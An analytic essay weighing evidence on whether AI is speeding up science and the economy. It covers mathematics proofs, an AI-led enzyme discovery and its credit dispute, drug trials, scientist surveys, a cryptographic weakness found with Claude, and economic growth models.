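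None of these results gives engineers much to build straight away. The Unique Games Conjecture is mainly about what fast algorithms can't do, and number theorists had long ago worked out many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it was true. The methods in the proofs may turn out to be more useful than the theorems, but somebody has to understand them first. AI's speed in mathematics is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do, but much weaker evidence that technology in general is accelerating.

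### Biology and medicine

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. The search used nearly 20,000 hours of agent time, about as many hours as one person works in ten years.

Credit for the result is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that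 its biology team couldn't read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

If Mestre is right about the human guidance, the episode is weaker evidence that AI can choose a good question than Anthropic's account suggests. Either way, the agents did only the computational part of the work. In early October nobody knew what the enzymes were for, and finding out takes laboratory work, which another 950 agents reading databases can't replace.

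Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, a program from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that found a possible drug for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, one of the main causes of blindness. Robin and a similar system, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, can read the literature, develop hypotheses and analyse data in hours, work that usually takes a team weeks or months. Researchers have validated Co-Scientist's work in three areas of biomedicine, but Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) concludes that experiments have so far confirmed few AI discoveries.

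Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. On 9 September 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last large trial before approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), reports that the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

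AI can't shorten trials of lung drugs much, because doctors have to observe patients' lungs for years. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, making discovery ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4, and even instant discovery would leave eight. Some of the remaining delay is institutional, and better scheduling could reduce it by weeks. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their Phase 3 results.

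AI could still bring more good drugs into trials, or drugs that are less likely to fail. If the success rate rose from one candidate in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. A single drug that hasn't finished its trial can't show whether this is happening.

### Does cheap checking explain the order?

The results came roughly in the order that MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted, and an obvious explanation is that the earlier ones were easier to check. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google, explains that formal rules determine whether a proof is right, while researchers have to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out what it does. Easy checking supplies the training material that Naam described, and it also lets a trained model test its own attempts.

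Protein structures don't fit this explanation so well. Determining one by experiment is slow and expensive, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million of them and won its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. It succeeded because it could learn from the many structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science, rather than in fields with the most sophisticated mathematical models. So a better rule may be that AI advances fastest where answers are easy to check or where many verified answers already exist.

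A capable model will succeed first where results are easy to check, but this rule doesn't explain the timing. Computers could check formal proofs decades before an AI system could find a difficult one. Models first had to become capable, which took better training and a great deal of compute.

The companies' choices may also partly explain this order. Hall describes how they turned to mathematical proofs to show off what their models can do, and proving a famous conjecture is better advertising than improving a procedure for growing cells. If they had spent as much on automated laboratories, biology might not look as far behind, though it probably wouldn't have caught up. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing automated laboratories can run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.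 Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

Theoretical physics falls in between, because a calculation can be easy to check even when its importance is hard to judge. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations. The toolkit solved 30 complex integrals from particle physics, half of them for the first time. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that the approach led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months, on subjects from the growth of trees to the stress patterns of words.

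Schwartz cautions that Claude's results were often correct but unremarkable. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model. Schwartz could judge Claude's claims in his own field but tended to accept them in other fields. Anthropic published his account on its research site, so the account is unlikely to exaggerate the model's faults. His account suggests that an easy check on correctness speeds up the production of true statements, but that finding the important ones still takes an expert.

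### More ideas than anyone can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, provides the best evidence on AI in ordinary scientific work. The study surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

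With the AI assistance that scientists reported in 2026, someone who works 40 hours a week could do the same work in 33, about 1.2 times as fast. A century of progress in a decade would take a 620-fold increase in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse are writing about AI that replaces researchers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show how far the reported assistance is from what the forecast requires.

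The survey may also overstate the gain. The researchers recruited through online panels, which could attract people who use AI a lot, and METR's first trial showed how badly people can misjudge the time AI saves them. Checking the AI's output also reduces the benefit. Of those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

Whether the extra ideas get tested may matter more than the hours. About 41% of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a shrinking one. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as running experiments and collecting data. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) similarly treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for governments and funders.

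A laboratory can benefit from extra ideas even as its backlog of untested ones grows. If it can test ten ideas a year and AI raises its supply from 12 a year to 50, the backlog grows 20 times as fast, but the laboratory can now pick the best ten out of 50. This helps a lot if somebody can tell which ideas are best, but otherwise hardly at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a vast AI workforce to be very good at choosing and designing experiments. Current models give less reason for confidence, since Schwartz found he couldn't trust Claude to judge what is interesting.

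OpenAI's study of its own users points to a similar division of labour. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. However, all of them had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so few of them were likely to be sceptics.

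By speeding up reading and writing, AI may increase the number of papers more than the number of discoveries. *Could AI slow science?*, an essay in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by any available measure stayed constant or slowed. The essay compares AI tools to extra lanes on a motorway where a toll booth causes the delay.

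A Nature study of 41 million papers supports part of this worry. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* reports that, in the study, scientists who adopt AI publish three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics that scientists study shrinks by almost 5%. Ambitious scientists with plenty of data may be the most likely to adopt AI, so the tools probably don't account for the whole difference in output. The narrowing is harder to dismiss, because AI works best where data already exist, which gives scientists a reason to study the same topics.

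### Large effects from small inputs

Cryptography provides a clear example of "asymmetric" in Suleyman's sense, where a small input has a large effect. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Then one researcher, working with Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, July 2026). The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000.

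Cryptographers usually measure a key's strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work an attacker has to do. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

The $100,000 input was small only for somebody who already had the model. It doesn't include what Anthropic spent on developing Mythos Preview, or the years of published mathematics that the model was trained on. A hobbyist can buy Suleyman's drones, but the company that controls the model can refuse a suspicious customer or watch what customers do, at least until a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download.

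One success is also weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. If researchers tried 50 other schemes and found nothing, the expected cost of breaking one would be about $5 million instead of $100,000. That would still be cheap for a government but not for most criminals.

In this case, defenders gained more than any attacker. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users were harmed, and the standards body avoided a bad choice. Defenders can run the same search as attackers, and can do so first if developers give them early access to new models.

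Defenders' advantage shrinks once a system is in use. An attacker can exploit a weakness as soon as it appears, but defenders have to replace the weak part on every machine that relies on it, including machines at organisations that haven't updated their systems for years. If finding a flaw takes 60 hours and replacing an algorithm takes five years, making the search ten times faster cuts the attacker's time to six hours but shortens the defender's five years by only 54 hours. Faster discovery helps both sides equally only if repairs speed up as well.

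The imbalance between attack and defence could be greater in biology than in software. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. MacAskill and Moorhouse list bioweapons and drone swarms among the dangers that fast technological progress could bring, partly because institutions would have little time to respond. AI can also help defenders detect an outbreak or design a vaccine sooner, but how much that helps depends on the slow steps that follow.

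### When economic growth would explode

Faster discovery wouldn't necessarily make the economy grow much faster. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025), distinguishes between using AI to automate research and development and using it to automate the production of goods and services.

Automating production has the more certain effect. At present, machines need workers, so piling up machines without adding workers brings less and less. If machines could do everything workers do, output would be:

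output = A × K + B × L

Here K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. A is the number of new machines that one machine can make in a year. If A is 0.5 and all the machines make more machines, their number grows by 50% a year without more workers. If research also raises A, the percentage rises every year and growth is super-exponential. The share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero, though wages may rise or fall.

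Automating research alone has a small long-run effect in the standard model. Trammell and Korinek use an economy-wide estimate of about one third for λ/β, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's 0.31. At that value, long-run growth in output per person is a third of population growth if people do the research and half if machines do it. If the population grew by 1% a year, fully automating research would eventually raise growth in output per person from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

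Technology could advance very quickly for years before the long-run limit took hold, and these advances might include machines that can automate production. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months.

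If AI does the research and also part of the production, the two loops strengthen each other. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. Let α be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines and other capital rises by 1%. Growth becomes explosive if:

(λ/β) / (1 − α) > 1

With λ/β at one third, α has to exceed two thirds, about twice its present value. On these figures, automating every laboratory wouldn't be enough unless machines also did a large part of the work elsewhere. Natural resources don't change this result much for now, because their owners receive less than 5% of income. That leaves room for α to rise as far as 0.95, well above the threshold.

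The ratio averages one third across the economy but varies widely between sectors. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence of a ratio of about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for AI software. Models that treat these sectors separately, such as the network model of Davidson and colleagues, can therefore produce explosive growth with much less automation elsewhere. But the high ratio for chips assumes that the industry gained nothing from research in other fields, which is hard to believe because chipmaking depends on advanced optics and chemistry. AI research might also need information that only real economic activity produces, such as records of how people do their jobs. Its progress would then depend on the growth of the ordinary economy, however many virtual researchers there were.

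MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate how fast production could expand. A robot that replaces a worker on $50,000 a year could work about five times as many hours, bringing in $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it would earn back its $100,000 price in less than six months. This assumes a robot that can do the whole job, which the general-purpose robots of early 2025 couldn't. It also assumes that the work stays as valuable when there are millions of robots to do it, so the estimate is more accurate for early robots.

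The economic data show no explosive growth so far. The economist William Nordhaus proposed several signs that it was approaching, including a rising growth rate and a soaring share of investment in information technology. Trammell and Korinek report that neither sign appears when his analysis is updated to 2025. They also cite research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that found only modest productivity gains from language models.

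This is good evidence against the view that a broad acceleration had already begun by 2025. It is much weaker evidence about what comes next, both because the data end before the models of 2026 and because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, conventional statistics would give very little warning if growth took off from automated research. But the absence of anything unusual so far doesn't support the theory that growth will take off this way, since the theory predicts nothing unusual beforehand. Anyone looking for an early sign has to study research inside AI companies, as METR did at Anthropic.

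### Adoption and invention

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that faster invention would transform the economy quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a technology's effects depend on how fast people and organisations change the way they work, which has always been slow. For example, factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign whole buildings and retrain workers. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

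Nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day, so people adopted the tools far faster than factories adopted electric motors. Yet those scientists saved only about seven hours a week and ran into bottlenecks in their laboratories. Reorganising work around a tool takes much longer than buying it, so OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could increase their combined revenue nearly fivefold in 2025 while national productivity hardly changed.

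One reply is that AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else. OpenAI's researchers used 11 times as much agent time in October 2026 as in May, and they didn't need to satisfy a regulator or rebuild a factory to do so. If the feedback loop runs mainly inside such companies, slow adoption by hospitals and banks won't slow the loop directly. It could still do so indirectly, because customers' money helps pay for chips, and investors may not keep covering the shortfall if customers see too little benefit.

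AI may also get better at helping organisations adopt it. People had to redesign factories to make full use of electric motors, but an AI agent can do some of the equivalent work itself, such as rewriting an old program or retraining the staff who use it. This would help most in organisations that already do everything on computers. It would help less where adoption is delayed because people need evidence that a system is safe, since an agent's assurances about itself shouldn't count for much.

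Competition could also shorten the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if fast industrial growth became possible, a few countries that removed their restrictions would soon outgrow the rest and put pressure on them to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor's history is a weaker guide here, because a factory owner who put off electrification in 1900 lost a modest advantage each year, while a country that delayed as other economies doubled every two or three years would lose about half its relative size in that time. Such growth would first require machines that can replace workers in production, though, and until they exist, the slow adoption of electricity remains the better guide to what employers will do with AI.
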